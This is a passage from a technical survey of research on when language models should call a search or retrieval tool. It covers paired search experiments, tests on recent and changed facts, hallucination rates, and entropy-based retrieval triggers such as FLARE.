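There are 21 model-task pairs across the three tasks. Always searching scored higher than letting the model choose in six pairs and lower in three. The other 12 were ties, and in six of those the model chose to search every time.

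Two of the three losses were large. On InVivoQuery, GPT-OSS-120B scored 12 points lower with forced search than when it chose for itself, and 8 points lower than when it never searched. On BFCL, forced search lowered GPT-5.5's score by 9 points compared with its own choice. Because BFCL answers are either right or wrong, the published scores determine the size of each of the four groups. Search changed 11% of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 19% from right to wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B on the same questions, the figures were 41% and 3%. Always searching on BFCL was therefore close to the best possible policy for GPT-OSS-120B, but worse than never searching for GPT-5.5.

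Some of GPT-5.5's apparent losses may come from questions whose answers change over time. BFCL includes "Who is the richest billionaire in China?", and a search could return a newer answer than the reference. Short extracts may also mislead a model that would have been right without them.

An example from the Entity task shows another way search can lower a score. GPT-OSS-120B answered a question about "Sky Blue" from memory by describing the colour, and scored 1.0. When it was given search results, which were mostly about an English football club with that nickname, Coventry City, it described the club and an American women's team, and scored 0.58. The second answer would still be more useful to someone asking about the football club. The score counts only the share of correct claims, so safe generalities tend to score higher than specific details.

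Forced search seemed to harm completeness and relevance less often than factual accuracy. A judge model also rated GPT-OSS-120B's answers from 1 to 5 on completeness and relevance. Among answers that had earned a 5 from memory, forced search lowered the completeness score for 11.4% and the relevance score for 8.5%. In comparison, factual accuracy fell for 32% of the answers in the high band. The 1 to 5 scales are too coarse for a close comparison, but the results suggest that search often adds wrong details to an answer that still addresses the question.

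### Stated need and actual searches

A model could decide badly when to search because it misjudges what it knows, or because it doesn't act on a sound judgement. To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues also asked each model whether it needed help, without describing the search tool. Of their three prompts, one required a yes-or-no entry in a fixed format, one asked whether the model needed help, and one asked whether it knew the answer.

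The models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-120B judged fairly well when it needed help and mostly searched accordingly, but its searches often didn't match the questions where search would improve the answer. Llama3.2-3B searched on every entity, regardless of whether it had stated that it needed help. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need, and sometimes searched after stating that it needed no help.

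The statements of need also changed noticeably with small changes in the wording of the question. When a developer asks a model whether it needs to search, the answer therefore partly reflects how the prompt is worded.

### Searching on a budget

Choosing well matters more when the model can't search every time. When only the first 100 searches that each model chose to make for the 500 entities were counted, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.68, while random searching with the same limit would have scored 0.64. Qwen3-30B-A3B did slightly better than random, at 0.74 against 0.72. The three models that searched almost every time had no real advantage, because their first 100 searches were for nearly the same entities as the first 100 questions. Gemma, for example, scored 0.63, against 0.64 for random searching.

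Wu and colleagues then told the models about the limit. Each prompt gave a total budget of $10,000, the price of one search, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. At higher prices, the model could afford fewer searches. One version of the prompt also stated how many searches remained, while the other required the model to work that out.

Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the limit, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even at prices above $50, where the budget covered fewer than 200 searches. When the prompt didn't state the number of searches left, every model failed to control its spending. Information about cost also reduced the improvement from search, slightly for most models and substantially for Mistral and Llama.

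The paper compares the models' choices with the best possible set of searches and finds weak agreement, which gets weaker as the search budget grows. This is a harsh standard, because the best set depends on all 500 questions and the model gets only one at a time. Random searching is a fairer baseline, and only two of the open models clearly beat it. Exceeding the search budget is easier to fix, since the surrounding software can count searches and refuse further ones. Wu and colleagues also allocated searches somewhat better by using small classifiers based on a model's internal states, which a later section covers.

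### Turning paired runs into training labels

Paired runs can also teach a model when to search. Kim (2026), in *When Should LLMs Search?*, a workshop paper, ran small models on each question with and without search and gave the question one of three labels:

- **NO_SEARCH** means that the model succeeds without search.
- **SEARCH** means that the model fails without search and succeeds with it.
- **UNSOLVED** means that the model fails either way.

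What counts as a good answer depends on the type of question. For "What is Lothrop Stoddard's occupation?", the model needs the right fact, which search can supply. A question about the capital of Georgia could refer to the country or the US state, so the model should ask which one the user means. Search can make the response worse here if it turns up one of the capitals and the model gives it without asking.

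Kim trained two small models, Gemma E2B and Qwen3.5-4B, on these labels in two stages. The models first learned to imitate examples of the right decision (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of a better and a worse decision (preference optimization).

The main measure was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for choosing to search and one for choosing not to. Each score is high only if the model makes that choice in most of the cases where it is right and in few others. This F1 differs from the word-overlap F1 used to score answers. On questions where the labels identified a right choice, training raised macro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.82 for Gemma and from 0.71 to 0.84 for Qwen.

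Gemma and Qwen started with almost the same score, but Gemma mainly learned to stop searching when it didn't need to, while Qwen also learned to search in cases it had been missing. A single instruction to search more, or less, could not have helped both models in this way. According to Kim, the gains came from better decisions on individual questions and not just from a change in how often the models searched. Questions remained UNSOLVED for several reasons, including the models' limited ability, the limited amount of retrieval, and the models' failure to use evidence they had found.

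A higher macro-F1 doesn't necessarily mean more right answers. The NO_SEARCH label covers both questions that the model gets right only without search and questions that it gets right either way. An unnecessary search loses a right answer only on the first kind, but macro-F1 counts both errors the same. Macro-F1 is also a poor measure of a system that always searches. Such a system never chooses NO_SEARCH, so its F1 for that label is zero and its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5, however accurate its answers are.

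### How solid the comparisons are

Many of the differences in these experiments are small, and Wu and colleagues report one run per setting. On the Entity task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.01 higher when it always searched than when it never did. But the published averages imply that search changed its score by 0.17 on a typical question, upwards on some and downwards on others. With 500 questions, the standard error of the 0.01 difference is at least 0.008, so the true effect could easily be zero. The evidence of harm on BFCL is stronger, because the 8-point drop from never searching to always searching has a standard error of about 3 points.

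Single runs also exaggerate the distance to the hindsight optimum, for the reasons given in the previous section. In *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, which also studies the choice between open models, Chen (2026) found that noise from single runs accounted for 12–36% of the reported gap between the actual and best choices. If the same share applied to GPT-5.5 on the Entity task, its 9-point gap would shrink to 6–8 points. The problem may be smaller for the open models, which ran at a setting that makes their output nearly repeatable.

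The use of GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness. Three people reviewed its verdicts on a sample of 100 answers and agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of them. This agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts were accurate, because the reviewers saw each verdict before deciding whether they agreed. The third reviewer's disagreements also matched the other two reviewers' few disagreements hardly more often than chance. Wu and colleagues treat the review as a limited check.

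The judging method may also favour search. GPT-4o checked claims on the web and was told to mark any claim it was unsure about as incorrect. A true fact the model remembered could fail this check if few pages mention it, while a claim copied from a prominent page would probably pass even if the page was wrong. This matters most for the names without a Wikipedia page.

Other parts of the set-up probably made search less helpful. The models saw only short extracts and could write no more than 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. The paper acknowledges that results under this limit may understate the value of search for models that can reason at length about what they find.

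Differences in search rates between models are the hardest results to interpret because the models didn't all get the same prompt. Gemma's was handwritten and included an instruction to use tools only when it truly needed outside information, yet Gemma still searched on 92% of entities. The other open models got equivalent instructions in their own tool-calling formats, and OpenAI's software assembled the prompt for GPT-5.5. Each search rate therefore depends on both the model and its prompt. The comparison between policies for a single model is more reliable because the surrounding software stayed the same.

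### Whether to search every time

If accuracy is all that matters, there is a strong case for always searching. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, always searching was at least as accurate as letting the model choose in 18 of the 21 pairings. It also avoids failures like Mistral's, where one prompt wording led the model not to use a tool that would have raised its score by 13 points.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, argue that small models in particular should search rather than guess. They found that small models searched less than large ones, even though the small ones knew less. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate a model with 32 billion parameters on HotpotQA. Plain imitation raised its score from 42.3 to 47.9, still far below the larger model's 60.3. The small model had learned to answer some steps from memory, as the larger one did, but lacked the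 knowledge to do so. When they trained it only on examples in which the larger model looked everything up, it scored 57.6.

They also tested what happens when a model skips the searches it seems to need least. They used a separate confidence score to pick the queries that the model was most likely to be able to answer itself, and made it answer those from memory. The table shows how much performance on HotpotQA fell as a result.

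| Share of searches skipped | 32B model | Trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that small models should always search, but the small model's losses are suspiciously large. It made about 2.5 searches per question, so skipping 10% of them would affect at most a quarter of the questions. To lose 15 points from 57.6, the model would have had to fail on nearly all of those. It had been trained never to answer from memory, so the test may partly measure how badly it handles an unfamiliar instruction. The result for the 32B model is easier to trust. It shows that a capable model can skip a tenth of its searches with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that skipping them improves its answers.

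Constant search can make answers much less accurate than no search, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B on real users' questions and GPT-5.5 on short factual ones. GPT-5.5, the only leading commercial model in the comparison, gained at most 2 points from constant search on any of the three tasks. If other strong models behave the same way, the accuracy argument for constant search will weaken as models improve. Liu and colleagues also note that their approach assumes accurate search results, which the open web doesn't guarantee.

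The other objection to constant search is the number of extra searches it takes. On the Entity task, moving from GPT-OSS-120B's own choice to constant search takes 70 more searches per 100 questions and adds 4 points, or about 18 extra searches for each gain equal to one fully correct answer. The figure is about 8 for Mistral, which otherwise never searches, and nearly 70 for GPT-5.5, although rounding in the published scores makes that last estimate very loose. Eighteen searches may be worthwhile for one more correct answer about a medicine, but less so in a casual chat where each search makes the user wait.

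## Tests on facts the model cannot know or that have changed

A paired experiment shows which questions needed a search only after the model has answered each one with and without searching. Researchers can also test for missed searches by choosing questions that a model is likely to get wrong from memory, because the fact is recent, has changed since the model's training or is too obscure for most models to recall. If a model answers such a question without searching, it has probably made a mistake. These questions alone can't detect unnecessary searches, since a model that searched every time would never miss a needed one. Good tests therefore add questions that need no search, or repeat the same questions with search switched off.

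### Questions from two days of news

Pathirage and Srijomkwan had a small OpenAI model generate 200 questions from news articles dated 17 or 18 November 2025 and 200 general questions on related themes. As far as the researchers knew, the articles were published after the tested models' training cutoffs. Five commercial models each answered all 400 questions twice, once without search and once with their vendor's search tool available.

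On the general questions, every model scored between 98.5% and 99.5% without search, so searching could barely improve their accuracy. On the news questions, the models scored only 19–39% without search, mainly because they chose "not enough information" on 43–77% of them. When they did pick an answer, they were right 69–79% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Some questions contained strong hints that could help a model work out the answer without having seen the news. For example, a metal priced in rupees per 10 grams is probably gold.

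| Model | Searched, general questions | Searched, news questions | News accuracy, no search tool | News accuracy, search tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 37% | 83% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 24% | 83% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% (unverified) | 64% (unverified) | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | unknown | unknown | 32% | 59% |

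GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were good at deciding when to search. GPT-5 mini skipped the search on 17 news questions and still got 11 of them right, so skipped searches account for at most 6 wrong answers in 200, or 3 percentage points. For Grok 4 Fast, they account for at most 4.5 points. Most of the two models' remaining failures came after a search. Some of those may be due to flaws in the test, because a few questions referred to "the article" without naming it and some of the reference answers were wrong.

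Mistral Small often declined to answer news questions for lack of information when it could have searched, a failure that a count of wrong answers would not show. It searched on 39 of the questions and got 38 right. On the other 152, it abstained 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times. Pathirage and Srijomkwan point out that the model may simply tend to abstain, but without search it abstained on at most 0.5% of the general questions. This suggests that it did detect that it lacked information on the news questions but didn't search for it.

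Gemini's search rate is unusable because the researchers' software recorded a search whenever the model returned any response, and so recorded one on all 400 questions. The rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, is doubtful. The software recorded 124 searches on news questions, but the model abstained after 79 of them. In 31 of those 79 cases, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, so the search results may never have reached the step that produced the final answer.

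The prompts also differed. GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to search only for current or obscure information, because of how the software called it. Grok did receive it and searched just as selectively, so the instruction alone can't explain why Mistral searched so little.

A more serious complication is that 58% of the news questions contained an explicit time cue, such as "2025", "November" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. The models could have used these words to decide when to search, without assessing their own knowledge. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a cue and 82% of those without, Grok on 99% and 77%, and Mistral on 34% and 2%. Time cues therefore account for only part of the result, since GPT-5 mini's 82% is still far above the 1% of general questions on which it searched. The news questions may have had other recognisable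 features, such as very specific figures and unfamiliar names.

### Changes that the request doesn't mention

People often ask for things that depend on recent events without mentioning those events. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested whether models look for such events. They collected Wikidata records of 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' known training cutoffs. Two of Google's Gemini models, one of which was also tested, wrote two kinds of question about these events.

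A direct question asks about the change itself, as in "Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?" An indirect question never mentions the person, but the change affects how it should be answered. In Hoare's case, the user is compiling an anthology on programming languages and asks which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword. Hoare would have been an obvious suggestion until he died in March 2026. A model passes if it doesn't recommend him as someone who could still write it.

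A model could also pass by luck if it happened not to name Hoare. To prevent this, the researchers gave each model the requests three times with search switched off and kept only those for which the model recommended the person every time. By construction, each model therefore scored zero from memory on the remaining requests. The researchers then tested eight models on up to 200 requests of each type, at low and high reasoning effort. For most models, the low setting meant no reasoning before the answer.

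The table gives the results when all the models used the same search tool and the same instructions. The instructions included the date and a training cutoff, and were to search if a fact might have changed since that cutoff.

| Model | Deaths: direct, high effort | Deaths: indirect, low effort | Deaths: indirect, high effort | Offices: indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% | 91.4% |
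| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 35.5% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 31.0% | 77.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 77.5% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | no result | 78.0% | 92.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.5% | 86.5% | 93.5% |

The models could nearly always find out that someone had died when asked directly, but they often recommended the same person when the question didn't ask about the death. The problem also occurred with six of the vendors' own search tools, where the median gap in accuracy on deaths between direct and indirect questions was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort.

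Much of the gap comes from requests on which Claude Opus 4.7 never searched. At low effort, it ran no search on 68% of the death requests, and it was right on 79% of those where it searched at least twice. If it had failed every request without a search and succeeded on the rest at that rate, it would have scored about 25%, close to its actual 26.5%. At high effort, it ran no search on 23% of requests and was right on 78% of those where it searched at least twice. The same calculation gives 60%, which matches its actual score. Its success rate after searching was close to that of the other models, whose median was 82%.

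GPT-5.4 searched far more often at high effort than at low effort. On 200 death requests given to five of the models, it ran no search for 58.5% at low effort and 2.5% at high effort, where it typically made 16 queries per request. Its accuracy across all 200 rose from 26% to 90.5%.

### How the searches went wrong

Phukan and colleagues sorted the failures into four types:

- **No search, or an unrelated one.** None of the model's queries could have revealed the change.
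- **An indirect search.** The model looked for something that might have revealed the change, such as the person's recent public appearances, but didn't ask about the change itself. Such searches can mislead, because they often return reports from shortly before the event.
- **A direct search that failed.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025" when considering a car builder who had died in February 2026. The researchers suspect that poorly phrased queries caused many failures of this type.
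- **A reasoning error.** GLM-5.1 found a headline announcing the death of the quarterback Craig Morton and still recommended him to lead a museum's selection process.

The first type accounted for at least 75% of the failures on deaths in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort setting. Failures on offices were more varied, but in half of the combinations at least 50% of these failures involved no search, an unrelated search or an indirect one. A language model sorted the failures, and one of the researchers checked a sample. The researcher agreed with 98% of the labels for deaths and 81% for offices, where it was often debatable whether a search was indirect or unrelated.

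Raising the reasoning effort helped almost entirely because it made the models check more often. On deaths, it reduced failures of the first type by an average of 28.9 percentage points and raised accuracy by 28.1. Kimi-K2.6, which already searched for most of the deaths at low effort, didn't improve.

These scores don't show how often assistants make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept only requests that each model got wrong every time from memory. Those were 9% of the generated death requests for Claude Opus 4.7 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scoring is also lenient, since a model that drops Hoare and suggests someone else who has died still passes. The researchers did the filtering at low effort, so some of the gain at high effort could come from a model that thinks longer and happens to suggest other people.

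### Local rules and public services

Obscure facts pose a different problem, because a model may or may not have learned them. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,097 questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. The questions cover matters such as fees, deadlines and eligibility, from federal to local level, and all the answers come from official web pages. Each question has eight options, and a model must select every correct one and no others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78%, while five people with ordinary search engines and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions.

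The models scored an average of 10.0 points higher when they could run their own searches than when they had to answer from memory. When the software instead searched once with the exact wording of the question and gave the model the top three results, the gain over memory was less than 1 point. Models running their own searches could rephrase their queries and search in up to three rounds.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 searched on at least 99% of questions. The other seven models searched more selectively, and each searched much more often on local questions than on federal ones.

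| Model | Searched, federal | Searched, state or provincial | Searched, local | Searched, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 73% | 93% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 42% | 72% | 92% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 19% | 39% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 58% | 86% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 6% | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 9% | 14% | 43% | 23% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 57% | 76% | 90% | 75% |

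To test these choices, Liu, Zhong and colleagues took each model's accuracy on the questions where it chose not to search and subtracted its accuracy on the whole test with search switched off. A positive difference means that the model tended to skip searching on questions that were easier for it. Six of the seven models had a positive difference, from 4.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 12.9 for Mistral Large 3. This is good evidence that self-triggered retrieval can work, because most of the models tended to search on questions they were less able to answer, without special training for this test.

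The published figures also allow an estimate of the effect of those searches, assuming a model that decides not to search gives the same answers as it would without a search tool.

| Model | Right when it skipped the search | Questions it searched: right from memory (estimate) | Questions it searched: right after searching (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 57% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% | 41% | 59% |
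| GPT-5.2 Chat | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 70% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 90% | 60% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 45% | 28% | 59% |

For the six selective models, searching raised accuracy by an estimated 8 to 50 points on the questions they chose to search. They probably still searched too little. They were at least as accurate when searching on questions they found hard as when answering easier ones from memory, so some of the skipped searches would presumably have helped.

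The negative difference for Gemini 3 Flash is weak evidence that it skipped searches it needed. The estimate would mean that the model searched mainly on questions it could already answer, which is hard to believe because it searched most often on local ones. More likely, offering the tool changed the answers it gave from memory, since its overall accuracy was about 4 points lower with the tool than without it. A smaller effect of the same kind could distort the figures for the other six models.

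The search rates also don't prove that the models can detect gaps in their own memory, because a rule such as "search if the question concerns a city" would produce a similar pattern. The difference matters little to a user as long as local questions really are harder to answer from memory.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues also traced each wrong answer to a cause by giving the model the correct official page and asking again. If the model then answered correctly and hadn't searched the first time, they counted the failure as a skipped search. Skipped searches made up an average of 34.5% of failures across the ten models. Since three of the models almost never skipped a search, the share must have averaged about half among the other seven. But these shares overstate how many failures more searching would have prevented, because a search doesn't always find the right page. In another 37.6% of failures,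 the model searched but never retrieved the official page.

### Whether the model guesses or abstains

When a model skips a search it needed, the harm depends on what it does instead. Mistral Small mostly abstained on the news questions, which leaves users free to look elsewhere. In Phukan and colleagues' test, a model that skipped a needed search typically recommended someone who had died, without any warning to the user.

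Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses a factual recall test called AA-Omniscience to measure their tendency to guess. The current version has 3,000 open questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its main measure of guessing is the hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

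Leading models differ widely on this measure. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November 2026 was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates at the start of that month were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it doesn't show how often the model is wrong overall. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the early November results, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of questions wrongly and given partial answers or abstained on about 10%. That makes its hallucination rate roughly 70%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, so Claude Fable 5.1 gave more than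 four times as many wrong answers despite its higher accuracy.

The scoring rule from the section on costs, with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, shows what this means for a missed search. If the search would have led to the right answer, a model that skips it loses 1 point by abstaining and 4 by answering wrongly. If GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer on 59% of such questions and scores 0 on the rest, each missed search costs it

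$$0.59 \times 4 + 0.41 \times 1 = 2.77 \text{ points}$$

on average. For Gemini 4 Argon, with a rate of 4%, the cost is 1.12 points. Under plain accuracy, a missed search costs both models the same. A developer who cares about wrong answers should therefore make a model that guesses search more readily than one that abstains.

These rates can change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 51% isn't directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others.

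The rates may also be too optimistic for facts that have changed. A model has some chance of detecting that it never learned a fact and abstaining, but if it learned the fact before it changed, it still has an answer and may have no indication that the answer is out of date.

### Signs that a fact may be out of date

A model needs some sign that a fact may have changed since its training. Time words in the question are the simplest sign, but the user has to supply them. Developers can instead put the date and the model's training cutoff in its instructions, but that isn't enough by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 had both, along with an instruction to search for anything that might have changed, and still skipped the search on 68% of death requests. The date is useful only if the model also considers what could have happened since its cutoff.

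Models seem to distinguish, to some extent, between kinds of fact that change and kinds that don't. Phukan and colleagues describe an earlier study, *MuLan*, in which models answering from memory were less accurate and much less confident about facts of a kind that can change. In their own test, the gap between direct and indirect questions was usually smaller for offices than for deaths. They suggest that models are more inclined to check whether someone still holds a post because officeholders change routinely. The wording may also have helped, since a request for officials who can sign a pledge on behalf of their cities draws attention to the office, while the request for a foreword does not prompt a check on whether the writer is alive.

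How often a kind of fact changes isn't a sufficient guide to when to search. Phukan and colleagues argue that a model should also consider how much its answer depends on the fact. This is the threshold rule again. To take an invented example, suppose that each of five elderly people on a shortlist has a 5% chance of having died since the model's cutoff. The chance that at least one of them has died is

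$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

The model could reasonably answer from memory about any one of these people, but nearly a quarter of such shortlists would include someone who had died.

Instructing the model to verify everything would catch more of these errors, but it would take much more work. The assumption that matters is often unstated, such as that a suggested speaker is alive. The model would have to list its unstated assumptions, check each one for every candidate, and repeat the checks for any replacements.

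Checking assumptions also can't reveal a change that none of the checks cover. In an example from Phukan and colleagues, a user asks where to go on safari next month, but a drought has driven the animals away from a famous reserve. A model that checks its assumptions might confirm that the reserve is open and recommend it without searching for news of a drought. More recent training data would help even if it didn't include the event itself. For example, data that mentioned an approaching election or a person's failing health would give the model a reason to check what happened next.

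## Stated confidence and uncertainty scores as triggers

A system can decide whether to look something up based on the wording or subject of a question, or on the model's own output. The model can state whether it knows the answer, and software can measure how strongly the model favours one answer over others. Many systems retrieve when either signal indicates doubt. Doubt suggests that the model needs more information, but it is weak evidence that a search would help.

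### Asking the model whether it knows

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it is certain of its answer. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five models. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, GPT-4 got 49% right but expressed doubt about only 19% of its answers. The published shares imply that 76% of the answers it doubted were wrong, compared with 45% of those it was certain about, so its doubt helped predict errors. But it doubted only 28% of its wrong answers, so retrieval triggered by stated doubt alone would have missed most of the questions on which it needed help.

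Ni and colleagues also tested this gate on 500 of the questions. They gave GPT-4 one passage whenever it expressed doubt, which was 13.6% of the time, and compared a keyword retriever, a retriever that matches meaning, and passages known to contain the answer. The last column uses the formula for random searching from the section on paired experiments.

| Source of the passage | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Retrieve when in doubt | Random at the same rate |
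|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword retriever | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.610 | 0.589 |
| Meaning-based retriever | 0.592 | 0.698 | 0.622 | 0.606 |
| Passage with the answer | 0.592 | 0.866 | 0.676 | 0.629 |

The gate beat random retrieval with all three sources. It also beat both fixed policies with the keyword retriever, whose passage was relevant only 26% of the time. With better passages, the gate did much worse than always retrieving, because GPT-4 rarely expressed doubt.

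Prompting can make a model express more doubt, but the result depends heavily on the prompt. Challenging a small Llama 2 model's answers raised the share it was uncertain about from 17% to 97%, although the answers were the same. Asking for an explanation worked better, raising GPT-4's accuracy without retrieval from 0.592 to 0.666 and cutting the share of answers that were both certain and wrong from 30% to 21%. With the meaning-based retriever, the gate then scored 0.688 while retrieving for 21% of questions, close to the 0.698 for always retrieving. Most of that improvement came from better answers from memory, since the gate added only 2.2 points.

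Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, asked models directly whether they needed to retrieve. They collected 1,271 questions about recent news, obscure facts and invented personal diaries, and kept only those on which GPT-4's answer from memory shared no words with the reference answer. GPT-3.5 asked for retrieval on 49% of these questions and GPT-4 on 68% of a sample of 250. Phi-2, a much smaller model, asked for it on 94%, which may suggest that small models judge their own knowledge better.

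Results in an appendix to the paper suggest the opposite. The appendix adds 1,514 questions that GPT-2, a very weak early model, could answer from memory. The table combines the two sets of results to estimate how often each model requested retrieval on the easy questions.

| Model | Asked for retrieval when needed | Asked for retrieval on easy questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 39% | 42% |
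| Phi-2 | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 16% |

The three small models hardly distinguished between the two kinds of question, and Phi-2 triggered retrieval almost every time. GPT-4 distinguished them fairly well. On a mixed sample of 500 questions, it scored 64.4% when it chose whether to retrieve and 64.2% when it always retrieved, and it chose retrieval for only about 42% of questions. The test is easier than ordinary use, though, because it leaves out questions that GPT-4 can answer but GPT-2 can't.

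Zhang and colleagues then added the current date and four worked examples to the prompt. GPT-3.5 triggered retrieval on 86% of the questions that needed it, up from 49%, but its rate on the easy questions also rose, from about 29% to 49%. GPT-4's two rates rose by similar amounts, so the longer prompt mainly made it retrieve more often overall. Adding only the date lowered GPT-3.5's rate on the questions that needed retrieval to 37%.

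Some later models are much better at deciding when to search, as GPT-5 mini was with recent news, but a model's statements can still differ from its searches, as GPT-5.5's did.

### Token probabilities and entropy

Software can also measure uncertainty without asking. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At step $t$ it gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$. The simplest score is the probability of the token the model chose. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

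$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v).$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely, and 2 bits if four are. For an answer of $T$ tokens, a system can take the mean or the maximum:

$$H_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_{\text{max}} = \max_t H_t.$$

Suppose a user asks when a theatre opened and the model answers "In March 1924". This example uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

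| Token | Probability | Alternatives | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.60 | "It", 0.40 | 0.97 bits |
| March | 0.90 | "May", 0.10 | 0.47 bits |
| 1924 | 0.25 | three other years, 0.25 each | 2.00 bits |

The mean entropy is 1.15 bits and the maximum is 2.00. The maximum comes from the year, the most uncertain part of the answer. The mean also depends on the answer's length. If the model wrote a full sentence with nine more tokens of zero entropy, the maximum would stay at 2.00 but the mean would fall to 0.29 bits, even though the year would be just as uncertain.

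Both scores can also reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. The first token in the example has an entropy of almost 1 bit only because the model could have started a full sentence with "It". A score called SAR reduces this problem by giving more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the answer.

The gate in *Retrieval as a Decision* averages such scores over the first few tokens of a draft written without retrieval. Besides entropy, it can use the gap between the model's raw scores for the two most likely tokens. In the simplest setting, this means dividing the second-highest probability by the highest. In the example, the results are 0.67, 0.11 and 1, with a mean of 0.59. A short draft takes little compute, but it could end before the model reaches the year it is uncertain about.

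Token probabilities carry information about what a model knows. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) computes an uncertainty score from them and lets the model answer from memory whenever the score is below a threshold. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, as the threshold was raised, the model answered more questions from memory and the accuracy of those answers fell steadily. The score therefore ranked questions roughly by how likely the model was to answer them correctly, but this doesn't show where to set the threshold.

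### Agreement among sampled answers

A third signal comes from asking the model the same question several times, at a setting that makes its output vary. If the answers agree, the model probably has a stable belief. Suppose five attempts at the theatre question give "In March 1924", "March 1924", "It opened in March 1924", "In May 1931" and "March 1927".

Lexical similarity compares the wording of each pair of answers and takes the average. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count. Here the groups have three, one and one members. A simple version treats their shares as probabilities, which gives

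$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 2 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

The full method also uses the probability of each answer. A related score, EigValLaplacian, estimates the number of different answers from a network in which more similar answers have stronger links.

Comparing the text of the answers doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide, but generating several answers takes extra computation. Comparison also can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as naming an official who has since left office. The entropy of such answers may be low too.

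### How FLARE, DRAGIN, Rowen and SeaKR decide

Several systems combine one of these signals with their own way of searching. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, designed for long answers, works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without retrieving anything new.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least $\theta$, the system keeps the sentence.
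3. If any token falls below $\theta$, the system turns the draft into a search query.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved passages in its prompt.

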